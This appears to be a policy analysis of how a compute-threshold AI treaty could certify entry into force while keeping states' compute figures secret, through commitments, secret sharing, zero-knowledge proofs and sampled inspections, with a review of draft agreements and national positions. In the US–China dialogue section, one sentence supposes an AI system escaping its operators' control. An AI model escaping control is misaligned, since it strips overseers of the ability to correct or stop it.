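A threshold calculation would need only about 200 numbers even if it included every country, and these would fit on a few sheets of paper. Diplomats could deliver the sheets by hand, as the OPCW has asked for its confidential documents. Staff could add up the numbers on a computer that never connects to a network, and otherwise keep the sheets in a safe that two people must open together. Evidence for checking the declarations, such as purchase records or lists of sites, would be much bulkier and harder to keep offline, so inspectors might examine it in the declaring state and take away only their conclusion.

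Each government would also have to protect the records used to calculate its own figure, many of them on companies' networks. A treaty can do little to protect those records, but most would exist without it. The treaty would add risk mainly by bringing rivals' totals together in one place, where a few people must be able to read them even if the secretariat works offline.

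## Computing the result without showing anyone the figures

A treaty body could use cryptography to certify the threshold without anyone outside a state seeing that state's figure. It would rely mainly on commitments, which bind a state to a number without revealing it, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs hidden from one another.

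### Sealing a figure

To make a commitment, a state puts its figure m and a long random number r through an agreed formula and hands over only the output, C:

C = Commit(m, r)

The state opens the seal later by revealing m and r, and an inspector repeats the calculation to check that it gives C. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), a secure commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can work out m from C, and binding, meaning the state cannot open C as a different figure.

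The formula is usually a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The random number is needed because compute figures are easy to guess. Without it, a rival with a laptop could hash every whole number up to 100 million within minutes and find the one that produced the seal. A random number of 256 bits, or about 77 digits, creates far too many combinations to try.

A secretariat that destroyed its declarations could keep the seals to settle any later dispute about what a state had declared.

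### An escrow that opens in stages

If a state put a single seal over its whole declaration, it could not show an inspector one site without showing every site. Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for a way around this in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* because most nuclear states were reluctant to declare their warheads. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target those sites if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would seal the complete list at once and open it one entry at a time.

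The state hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single string remains. With four sites, it combines the hashes of sites 1 and 2 into one string and those of sites 3 and 4 into another. It then combines these two into the top string, which it gives to the inspector. To reveal the entry for site 4, the state shows that entry, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. The inspector uses these to recalculate the top string. If it matches, site 4 was on the original list, and the inspector has learned nothing about the other three.

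The scheme divides North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, of which perhaps 100 to 200 contain a site. Every point has a sealed entry, even if nothing is there, so the sealed entries don't reveal how many sites exist. Each entry also has layers, so North Korea could first reveal what kind of facility stands at a point, and only later how many warheads and how much plutonium it holds.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this escrow among the tools an AI agreement could use. A compute treaty could have one entry for each data centre, and a state would open an entry only if inspectors needed to check it.

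Perry and Zhukov adapt the idea to weapons that move. Whenever a warhead changes location or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends the other side a new sealed record linked to the previous one. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Because neither country trusts the other's hash function, the system runs an American and a Russian one and joins the two outputs end to end. A cheat would have to defeat both functions to change a record. Joining the outputs does less for secrecy, because a flaw in only one function could let someone read the record.

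### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Sealing hides each state's figure, but the certifier needs to know the sum of several figures. In additive secret sharing, a simple form of secure multi-party computation, each state splits its figure into random-looking pieces and sends each piece to a different office.

In the invented world of 100 units, suppose A, B and C have ratified and there are three offices. All sums are modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits. To share its 55, A picks two random numbers, 412 and 305, and then chooses 338 so that the three numbers add up to 1055, which reduces to 55.

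| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Sum | Modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 305 | 338 | 1055 | 55 |
| B | 700 | 150 | 170 | 1020 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 511 | 407 | 1008 | 8 |
| Office's total | 1202 | 966 | 915 | 3083 | 83 |

Each office adds up the pieces it has received. The three totals come to 3083, so the ratifiers hold 83 units. Office 1 received 412 from A, but it was equally likely to receive 412 whether A held 5 units or 95. Offices 1 and 2 learn nothing about A even if they combine their pieces, because the missing piece could turn their combined 717 into any figure from 0 to 999. A dishonest employee of one office could therefore leak only random numbers. This protection doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, so no future computer can break it.

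### Revealing only yes or no

Announcing the 83 would let B estimate A's figure by subtraction, as with any published total. Secure computation doesn't prevent this because, as *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023) points out, its guarantees cover the calculation and not the result the parties choose to disclose. The offices should therefore compute only whether the ratifiers have reached 60 percent, not their combined total.

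Most of that calculation is still easy. If the ratifiers hold R and everyone else holds N, the ratifiers have at least 60 percent when

2R − 3N ≥ 0

Each office can double the ratifiers' pieces and subtract three times the pieces from signatories that have declared but not ratified. For states that declare nothing, one office subtracts three times an agreed public estimate. Here R is 83 and N is 17, so the hidden result, 2R − 3N, is 115. A negative result would appear as a large number modulo 1000. For example, minus 1 would become 999. The offices therefore need only find out whether the hidden result is below 500.

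That last step is much harder, because no office can work out the answer from its own piece. The offices have to test the hidden number's binary digits, which involves multiplying hidden numbers. When two numbers are each split into three pieces, their product has nine terms, and six of them combine pieces held by different offices. So the offices must exchange more masked messages for each multiplication. Computers can do this quickly for numbers of this size, but the program is longer than one that only adds, and governments would find it harder to check.

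### The Boston wage study

Companies in the Boston area have used secure computation since the mid-2010s to measure pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that many firms supported the study but worried about lawsuits if their data got out, and that the outside organisations asked to hold the data had the same worry. Boston University proposed a method in which nobody would have to hold the data.

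Each company adds a huge random number, called a mask, to its pay totals. The university's server receives the masked totals, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, can read only the masks. Subtracting the sum of the masks from the sum of the masked totals gives the combined payroll. This is additive sharing with two pieces instead of three.

The first report covered 69 companies with 112,600 employees, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. The 2017 round covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, about 16 percent of the area's workforce, and found that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned. The system's builders, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, reported the 2017 figures in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*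 (2018). Massachusetts has since chosen Boston University to produce wage reports for the whole state, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

The project took two years to reach its first use, partly because the team had to explain the method to wary companies. Lapets and colleagues say the simplicity of additive sharing was critical in persuading people without technical training. A treaty that tested only the threshold would lose some of that advantage. The Boston team built a separate, more general system for calculations other than sums.

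Mistakes are also hard to fix when nobody can see the inputs. Companies could resubmit their data while a session was open, usually for about two weeks, but correcting an error afterwards was often impossible. In a related project in 2018, one of nine companies entered a number above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion, though the team was able to recover. A compute treaty would need both a modulus far larger than any plausible total and a trial run with made-up figures.

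The Boston study is only partly comparable to a treaty. Its companies, like the governments in the IMF's survey, had little reason to lie, and with 114 contributors, the published totals revealed little about most of them.

### Stopping false figures

Because nobody sees the inputs, a state could enter an obviously false number. If C entered 940 instead of 8, the ratifiers' total would be 1015, which is 15 modulo 1000, so entering 940 has the same effect as entering minus 60. Everyone else holds 17, so the ratifiers would appear to have less than half of the world's compute, and the treaty would not take effect. No office could detect the false entry from its own piece.

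A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so C could prove that its hidden figure lies between 0 and 100. Some of these proofs depend on public data generated in advance, and anyone who kept the secrets used to generate it could forge proofs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that generating this data honestly requires a trusted third party or additional tools such as multi-party computation.

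Some commitments can be added while still sealed, which makes simpler proofs possible. For example, combining a seal on 3 with a seal on 5 gives a seal on 8. To prove that its list of data centres adds up to its national figure, a state combines the seals on the entries, subtracts the seal on the national figure and opens the result. If the result is 0, the totals match, and the inspector has seen neither the entries nor the national figure. A could also seal its three pieces. Each office would check its own piece against its seal, and anyone could check that the three seals combine into the seal on A's 55.

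None of these proofs shows that the chips exist. For that, inspectors have to visit some of the sites, and the seals allow them to do so without seeing the whole list. Suppose a state seals one entry for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, stating where those chips are. A public random draw then picks some entries, the state opens them, and inspectors go and count. If a fraction f of the entries is invented, the chance that n picks include at least one of them is about

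1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the entries are invented, checking 22 at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding one. If only 1 percent are invented, it takes about 230 checks to get the same chance. Small falsifications would often go undetected, but they would affect the result only if the total was close to the threshold.

Making all entries the same size prevents a state from confining all its misreporting to one enormous campus. The number of entries would then reveal the national total, so the state would have to add blank ones and prove in zero knowledge that the entries it opened were drawn from the real ones. The draw must also take place after the entries are sealed, using a random source that neither side controls. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes something similar for nuclear missiles. A state would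 make a cryptographically protected declaration of its silos, and public random numbers would determine which silos it had to show to satellites to prove they were empty.

Random picks can catch a state that has overstated its compute to bring the treaty into force. A state that wants to delay the treaty would understate its compute by leaving data centres off the list, and no sample from the list would find them. The North Korean scheme addresses this by having a government that believes it has found a missing data centre give the coordinates. The accused state would then have to prove that the site was on its sealed list or let inspectors in. This would work only as well as the accuser's intelligence, and each challenge would reveal some of that intelligence.

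Inspection also reduces secrecy. If a state had 500 entries, inspecting 22 of them would reveal the location of at least 4 percent of its compute, and probably more, because inspectors who came to check one entry at a large campus would see the rest of the campus. Drafters could reduce the number of visits by requiring inspections only when the ratifiers' share was close enough to 60 percent for a false figure to change the result. But checking whether it was that close would require another secure calculation, which would itself reveal the answer.

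### Who runs the offices and the software

All three offices can rebuild every figure if they combine their numbers, since anyone who has 412, 305 and 338 can add them up. The Boston system had the same weakness, because the university and the council could in theory have combined their data. Companies relied on both wanting to protect their reputations and avoid legal liability.

A treaty could instead give the offices to governments that distrust one another. *Empowering SMPC* (2023) describes a Danish sugar-beet auction that worked partly this way. The buyer, Danisco, and two other organisations ran the computation together so that the farmers' bids stayed private. If the United States, China and a neutral country each ran one office, the United States and China could each be sure that nobody would reconstruct its figure, because its own office would never hand over the pieces it held.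 Other countries would have to trust at least one of the three.

However, any of the three governments could block certification by refusing to take part. Another method, Shamir's secret sharing, lets a chosen minimum number of offices finish the computation. With five offices and a minimum of three, two could drop out, but any three could collude to rebuild the figures. An office could also falsify its arithmetic. If office 3 reported 885 instead of 915, the ratifiers would appear to hold 53 units. The Boston system relied on its operators to follow the rules, but a treaty would need a version that detects this kind of cheating.

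Governments would also have to trust the software. A dishonest program could copy a state's figure before splitting it, and a faulty random number generator could make the pieces predictable. The best protection is probably for each state to write its own program from a published specification. Only American code, for example, would then handle the American figures before they were split.

Researchers working on AI agreements have also considered special hardware to protect such data. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could protect declarations of who owns compute, though they focus more on declarations of use. One option is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips. Both sides inspect a program in advance, and the chip runs only that program on their encrypted data and releases only a small output, such as "pass" or "fail". The threshold test would be easy to program because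 the chip would handle the figures as ordinary numbers. But every state would have to trust the chip's security and its manufacturer, and Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could break into current versions.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would issue receipts for the work that chips do. A company could use these receipts to prove that it had not trained a model above some limit, without revealing what it had run. The proof requires the receipts to add up to the data centres' total capacity. If the treaty later restricted training, a state's sealed compute figure could provide that total.

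### How long the secrecy must last

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep online traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

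For a compute treaty, the greater danger is that someone will copy today's encrypted messages and read them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they had the means. A spy who copied encrypted declarations in 2027 could read them whenever the encryption failed. Governments would probably want the figures kept secret for at least a decade, because even old figures show how fast a rival's compute has grown.

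The weak point would be the encryption that protects the masks. The Boston system relies on RSA, a widely used method. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. If RSA failed, someone who had recorded the masked totals and the encrypted masks could decrypt the masks, subtract them from the totals, and read every company's payroll.

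Newer methods can fail too. In July 2026, researchers using Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack did not affect any system in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

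Changing algorithms is a good way to keep seals binding. Finding two inputs that fit the same 256-bit seal by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so the main risk is a mathematical shortcut. Researchers found one for an older hash function, SHA-1, and produced two documents with the same hash, but experts had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest that states reseal their declarations with new functions if doubts arise. However, resealing cannot restore secrecy, because rivals may have kept the old seals and messages.

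Drafters also have to choose whether hiding the figure or preventing a state from changing it should get the stronger protection, because no commitment can make both unbreakable. If a seal could contain any figure, even unlimited computing power would not reveal the real one, but a state with that much power could open the seal as a different figure. Drafters of a compute treaty should choose perfect hiding, because the figure has to stay secret for years, while the seal has to stay binding only until the period for challenges and inspections ends. The simplest seals that can be added together already work this way. Many of them use elliptic curves, so if someone broke that mathematics, a state might be able to change its figure, but its rivals still could not read it.

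The pieces sent to the three offices are equally safe from future computers, provided that nobody intercepts them all. Diplomats could carry them by hand, leaving no encrypted messages to record. The offices would still have to exchange messages to test the threshold, but their computers could be kept in one guarded room and connected by cable only to one another.

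## What draft AI agreements propose and what the main compute holders would accept

The published drafts of AI agreements would give states' compute figures to an international body, and the most detailed draft would also pass them on to the United States and China. Cryptography could provide much more secrecy by hiding a national figure from every outsider.

### Who would read the declarations

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban large-scale AI training. So that others could check the ban, each party would send a technical body a register of every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available and network links, so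 anyone who read it would learn far more than a national total. The first register would be due within 120 days of entry into force, with updates at least every 90 days. Parties would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

The technical body must protect commercial and state secrets, but the same article requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, specifying that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Each would therefore see the other's registers and everyone else's. Other parties, such as Japan, would have no equivalent right, though the two powers could invite selected parties to closed discussions and show them what they needed. The drafters believe, probably correctly, that neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on anyone else's analysis.

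A register of sites could serve as a list of targets, because the draft also lets parties destroy the AI hardware of a state that is trying to build superintelligence. A party can withdraw after 12 months' notice, but the withdrawal article doesn't require the others to return or delete its registers.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on superintelligence, uses much of the same text but gives the two powers no special access. An international agency receives the registers. It must keep declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it tells all parties enough to judge for themselves. The draft has no equally clear rule for the registers. The agency has a general duty to protect secrets, and under *Article X* inspectors may report only what is pertinent to the treaty. But the article on chips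 also mentions "information sharing with Parties", so a government could reasonably read the draft as either keeping the registers confidential or allowing the agency to share them.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is shorter and vaguer. It would have states report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware to "relevant international authorities". The preamble supports research on privacy-preserving monitoring, but no article requires the reports to be kept confidential. Those authorities may not exist, because the treaty can start with two parties and commits them only to negotiate about creating an agency.

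The "Six Layers" paper by Baker and colleagues proposes a verification method, not a treaty. It calls for confidential declarations from organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips, and treats information about ownership as less sensitive than information about use. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open whether an independent body like the IAEA would do the checking or rival governments would check each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did. For a compute threshold, that choice largely determines whether national figures can stay confidential.

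| Proposal | What states or companies declare | Who reads it | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Technical body, United States, China | What happens to the data if a party withdraws |
| Online draft treaty | The same registers | International agency | Whether other parties see the registers |
| Compute-cap treaty | Amount and location of large concentrations | "Relevant international authorities" | Any duty of confidentiality |
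| "Six Layers" | Ownership and use of large clusters | An unspecified verifier | Which body that would be |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the size of compute resources among the facts a state might need to prove without exposing an AI system or proprietary information. That wording protects a company's model but doesn't clearly keep the national compute figure confidential.

None of these proposals makes entry into force depend on shares of compute, so none requires compute figures before the treaty starts. The MIRI researchers do sketch a path towards their agreement in which countries would share some figures beforehand. In its second stage, the United States and China would make annual confidential disclosures to each other about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries would volunteer less, such as how many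 large data centres they have. The researchers also point to START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which came with a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams.

A threshold treaty could borrow this bilateral exchange. By Epoch AI's count of owners, five American companies and China's companies together hold about 76 percent of world compute. If the United States and China both ratified, a 60 percent threshold would be met regardless of what other states declared. The two governments could compare figures privately and jointly tell the depositary that the threshold had been met. Smaller states would have to trust that statement, just as a depositary would have to trust any secretariat that reported only its conclusion.

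### The United States

The US government came close to collecting the compute figures it would need to certify a treaty threshold. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including each one's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

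The proposal covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100 chips, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each. A company with several sites of 50,000 H100s each could have avoided reporting them, unless fast links joined them into one cluster. Even a complete set of reports would therefore have added up to less than the national total.

President Trump revoked the order that had called for the proposal in January 2025, and no federal replacement followed that year. Stock-market rules require listed companies to report what they spend on equipment, but not how many chips they own.

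American law would have protected the reports fairly well. The Defense Production Act, on which the proposal relied, makes it a crime for officials to release information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential commercial information from public requests.

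These laws keep company information from the public and competitors. They were not designed for sharing it with a foreign-staffed secretariat, so a president who wanted to do that would probably need a new law. Congress passed such a law for chemicals in 1998, when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and exempted business information collected under the convention from public records requests. The government could share a national total more easily, because it could estimate the total from public sources and sales records without using any protected report.

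An American administration that wanted the treaty would probably agree to declare a national compute total, but it would resist listing sites or breaking the total down by company. This is an inference from past practice, since the US government has not stated a position on a compute threshold.

### China

The Chinese government already publishes national totals for computing power. According to a government report, China had 280 exaflops at the end of 2024 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), including 90 exaflops of "intelligent" computing, meaning mainly AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 788 exaflops of intelligent computing for mid-2025.

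Real growth cannot explain a ninefold rise in six months. The later figure is for 16-bit operations, while the earlier one was apparently for 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly. A treaty that required figures for "computing power" without specifying the numerical precision would risk the same confusion.

The 788 exaflops convert to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. If China's compute then grew at the world's recent rate, the total would have reached about 1.45 million by the end of 2025. That falls between Epoch AI's count by owner and ChinaTalk's higher estimate, so the official number is at least plausible.

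China may not object to publishing a national compute total, since its officials like to announce a large one as evidence of progress. But they don't say how much of it consists of Nvidia chips, how many of those were smuggled in, which companies hold them, or whether it includes the military's machines, so the total reveals little about smuggling. China has also stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in the TOP500, a public ranking it once led.

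A treaty declaration would be more dangerous to China than a press announcement because it would follow a common definition and inspectors might check it. Judging by China's reporting to the IMF, it might declare a defined total to a small staff but would probably refuse to itemise it.

### The European Union and the United Arab Emirates

European reporting rules mostly cover how compute is used. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must document the compute used to train them and notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. Officials must protect trade secrets in the information they receive. That information doesn't show how many chips are in Germany or France. The Commission's data-centre database gives a better indication because it includes published national totals for power demand.

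Part of Europe's compute is well documented because it is publicly funded. For example, the operator of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, publicizes that it has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. European governments would probably accept publication of national totals, since their countries have few large private holdings to keep confidential.

The United Arab Emirates has a different problem, because it buys its best chips under American export licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including the Emirates, to 790 million units of "total processing performance" over about two years. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit was about 50,000 H100s per country. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati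 company, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

The Emirates therefore can't keep much from Washington, but it might still want to hide its compute figure from Iran or Gulf competitors. It would also care a great deal about the counting rule, because American companies will own or use much of the hardware planned for Abu Dhabi. Counting chips by location would make the Emirates a significant holder, while counting them by owner would credit many of them to the United States.

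### How much is still secret

Public estimates are more complete for some compute holders than for others. Epoch AI's 71 percent estimate covers only five American companies. Chinese companies hold about 5 percent, which leaves about 24 percent for everyone else, including other American firms. The US share by owner could therefore be anywhere from 71 to about 95 percent, so it exceeds 60 percent even at the low end.

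| Holder | Public estimate of share | Main facts still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 71 percent by owner, about three-quarters by location | Smaller owners, classified machines |
| China | About 5 to 15 percent, depending on the method | Smuggled chips, rented capacity, military use |
| European Union | Partly visible through power data | Private AI clusters |
| United Arab Emirates | Small today, with very large plans | Who owns and uses each site |

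Governments know more about national AI compute than the public does. According to *Article V* from If Anyone Builds It, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. Detection becomes uncertain at 1,000 and quite difficult below 100.

These sizes allow a rough estimate of how much compute a state could conceal. In a world with 20 million H100-equivalents, a site of 10,000 is 0.05 percent of the total. A government could hide a few such sites, but hiding 5 percent of world compute would take at least 100, all equipped and staffed without drawing notice. This suggests that foreign intelligence agencies already know the largest holders' totals to within a few percentage points, and that secrecy mostly keeps the figures from smaller states, companies and the public.

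Satellite images show buildings and power lines but not which chips are inside, so a hall of older processors can look much like a hall of new ones.

Smuggled chips widen the gap between estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million H100s, or 0.5 to 5 percent of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's upper bound is 1.6 million.

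Military compute is even harder to estimate because no government publishes it. Sales records offer one way to estimate it, since the MIRI researchers expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Washington can obtain records from Nvidia and its distributors much more easily than Beijing can, so the United States can probably estimate its rivals' military hardware better than they can estimate its own, at least until they switch to chips made at home.

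### Leaving out military compute

Defence ministries would surely ask for an exemption, but none of the three draft treaties contains a general one. Miotti's caps apply to both civilian and military AI, and the two register-based drafts cover every large group of chips in a party's jurisdiction. The online draft provides only for the agency to adapt its checks to a site's sensitivity.

An exemption changes both sides of the calculation. If the ratifiers hold R, everyone else holds N, and they exempt military compute of m and k respectively, the ratifiers' share becomes

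(R − m) / (R − m + N − k)

The ratifiers' share stays the same only if ratifiers and non-ratifiers exempt the same fraction of their compute. In the invented world of 100 units, suppose A and C have ratified and together hold 63. If A truthfully exempts 8 of its 55 units as military and nobody else exempts anything, the share falls from 63 percent to 55/92, or 59.8 percent, and the treaty does not start.

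A state outside the treaty can cause the reverse error. If only A has ratified, its share is 55 percent. If B then relabels 10 of its 20 units as exempt, the worldwide count falls from 100 units to 90 and A's share rises to 61 percent, which would bring the treaty into effect.

Drafters would also struggle to define "military". Since 2022 the Pentagon has had a large cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so the same companies serve both military and civilian customers. A definition based on ownership would exempt almost none of this capacity, and one based on use would require records of what each chip was doing. A definition based on location would give governments a reason to put commercial chips on army bases. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, because inspections there would be harder and more likely to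 reveal other secrets.

A cap on exemptions would limit the damage. If each ratifier could exempt at most 10 percent of its compute, A and C would still hold at least 56.7 of 93.7 counted units, or 60.5 percent. But someone would have to know the exempted amount to enforce the cap, which defeats much of the purpose of exempting it. Including military chips in the national total without listing them separately would be simpler. A rival could still subtract its estimate of commercial compute from the total, but for the United States the error in that estimate could easily be larger than the whole military holding.

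### Who gains from a false figure

How large a lie a state would need depends on how close the ratifiers are to the threshold. Let t be the threshold and W the true world total. Ratifiers who fall short can reach the threshold by inventing

(tW − R) / (1 − t)

units. With a threshold of 60 percent and only A's 55 units ratified, that is 5/0.4, or 12.5. An outsider needs to invent fewer units to stop a treaty than a ratifier needs to hide. With A and C in, the ratifiers would have to conceal more than 7.5 units to drop below 60 percent, but B could achieve the same by overstating its compute by a little over 5.

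These tricks are much less useful at a 60 percent threshold, given the real distribution of compute. The five American companies' 71 percent can serve as the US share. If the United States stays out, the other countries hold at most 29 percent, and to reach the threshold they would have to falsely declare compute equal to 77.5 percent of the world's stock, or more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If the United States alone ratifies, outsiders would have to falsely declare over 18 percent, about 3.7 million units, to keep the treaty from taking effect. To do that alone, China would have to declare more than four times what Epoch AI credits to its companies, which analysts would notice.

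A 90 percent threshold would bring back the incentives to misreport. Suppose every state except China has ratified and China really holds 5 percent of the world's compute stock. China could block the treaty by declaring an extra 5.6 percent of that stock, roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Its declared total would match the higher public estimates, so the false figure would be quite hard to expose.

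China would also have conflicting motives. Reporting a large figure would give it bargaining weight and suggest that American export controls had failed, but reporting a small one would hide smuggled chips and military capacity. Its choice probably depends on whether the figure stays secret, because a large figure would have little value as a boast if only four officials read it.

A state's incentive to declare its compute accurately also depends on how the treaty later uses that figure. If the treaty later capped each state at, say, 110 percent of its declared compute, every state would have a reason to exaggerate beforehand. Drafters could discourage this slightly by making membership dues rise with declared compute, but no plausible fee would outweigh the benefit of a higher cap on an industry this valuable.

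The United States has less reason than any other country to lie about its compute. At a 60 percent threshold, it can block the treaty by refusing to ratify, so it doesn't need to misstate its figure. It may even prefer to publish the figure, because an American share of over 70 percent would remind every negotiator that the treaty can't take effect without the United States.

### The case for publishing every figure

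The arguments for secrecy assume that there is a secret to protect and that protecting it costs little. Both assumptions are open to attack.

At a 60 percent threshold, the outcome depends on whether the United States ratifies, which will be public knowledge. Large data centres are visible from space, and the intelligence agencies of rival states have presumably counted them. If so, keeping the figures secret would mainly withhold them from people who could do no harm with them, and also from people who could catch mistakes like the one Epoch AI corrected in its world total.

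Publishing the figures would also leave the secretariat with no secrets to protect, so it would not need cryptography, vetted staff or a safe. It would have no leaks to investigate, hackers would have little reason to target it, and no country could accuse it of leaking, as Iran has accused the IAEA. A small country could check the total before accepting a binding obligation based on it.

For the American figure, this argument is mostly right.

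Publishing national compute figures would be hardest for China to accept, because its figure could amount to an official admission that it holds smuggled chips. A US senator could quote that admission in a hearing on export controls, and even a good outside estimate would not have the same effect. China could stay out of the treaty rather than publish, and a treaty without China might be worth little even if it met its threshold. A small state with one large data centre would also have reason to object.

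Letting states choose whether to publish their compute figures would bring some of the benefits of publication. States that chose not to publish could declare their figures to the secretariat alone. The published figures would reveal little about the confidential ones as long as the depositary published no total.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Any of these arrangements would require the two largest powers to discuss compute, and they have only begun official talks on AI risk. After a summit in September 2026, the White House said that a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News reported that the two presidents had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US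 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, alongside a channel for incidents.

Neither the dialogue's stated subject nor an incident channel commits the two governments to exchange compute figures. For example, either government could warn the other that an AI system has escaped its operators' control without disclosing how many chips the government owns.

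The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, in a worse atmosphere. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that Xi was calling for cooperation while Trump faced a scandal involving Nvidia and the American chip restrictions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described the scandal as widening. Both reports appeared before the talks, so they can't show whether compute data came up or the dialogue had held its promised exchange.

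The dispute over chips makes national compute totals an awkward subject for both sides. A Chinese negotiator who offered a total would be giving evidence on export controls, and an American who asked for one would seem to be seeking that evidence. In the sequence proposed by MIRI researchers, the two governments exchange information on data-centre capacity only after a joint declaration by their leaders and some early, limited sharing of information. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble those early steps. As a modest next step, technical experts could agree on a unit of compute and a rule for chips rented abroad, which would require no figures from either government.
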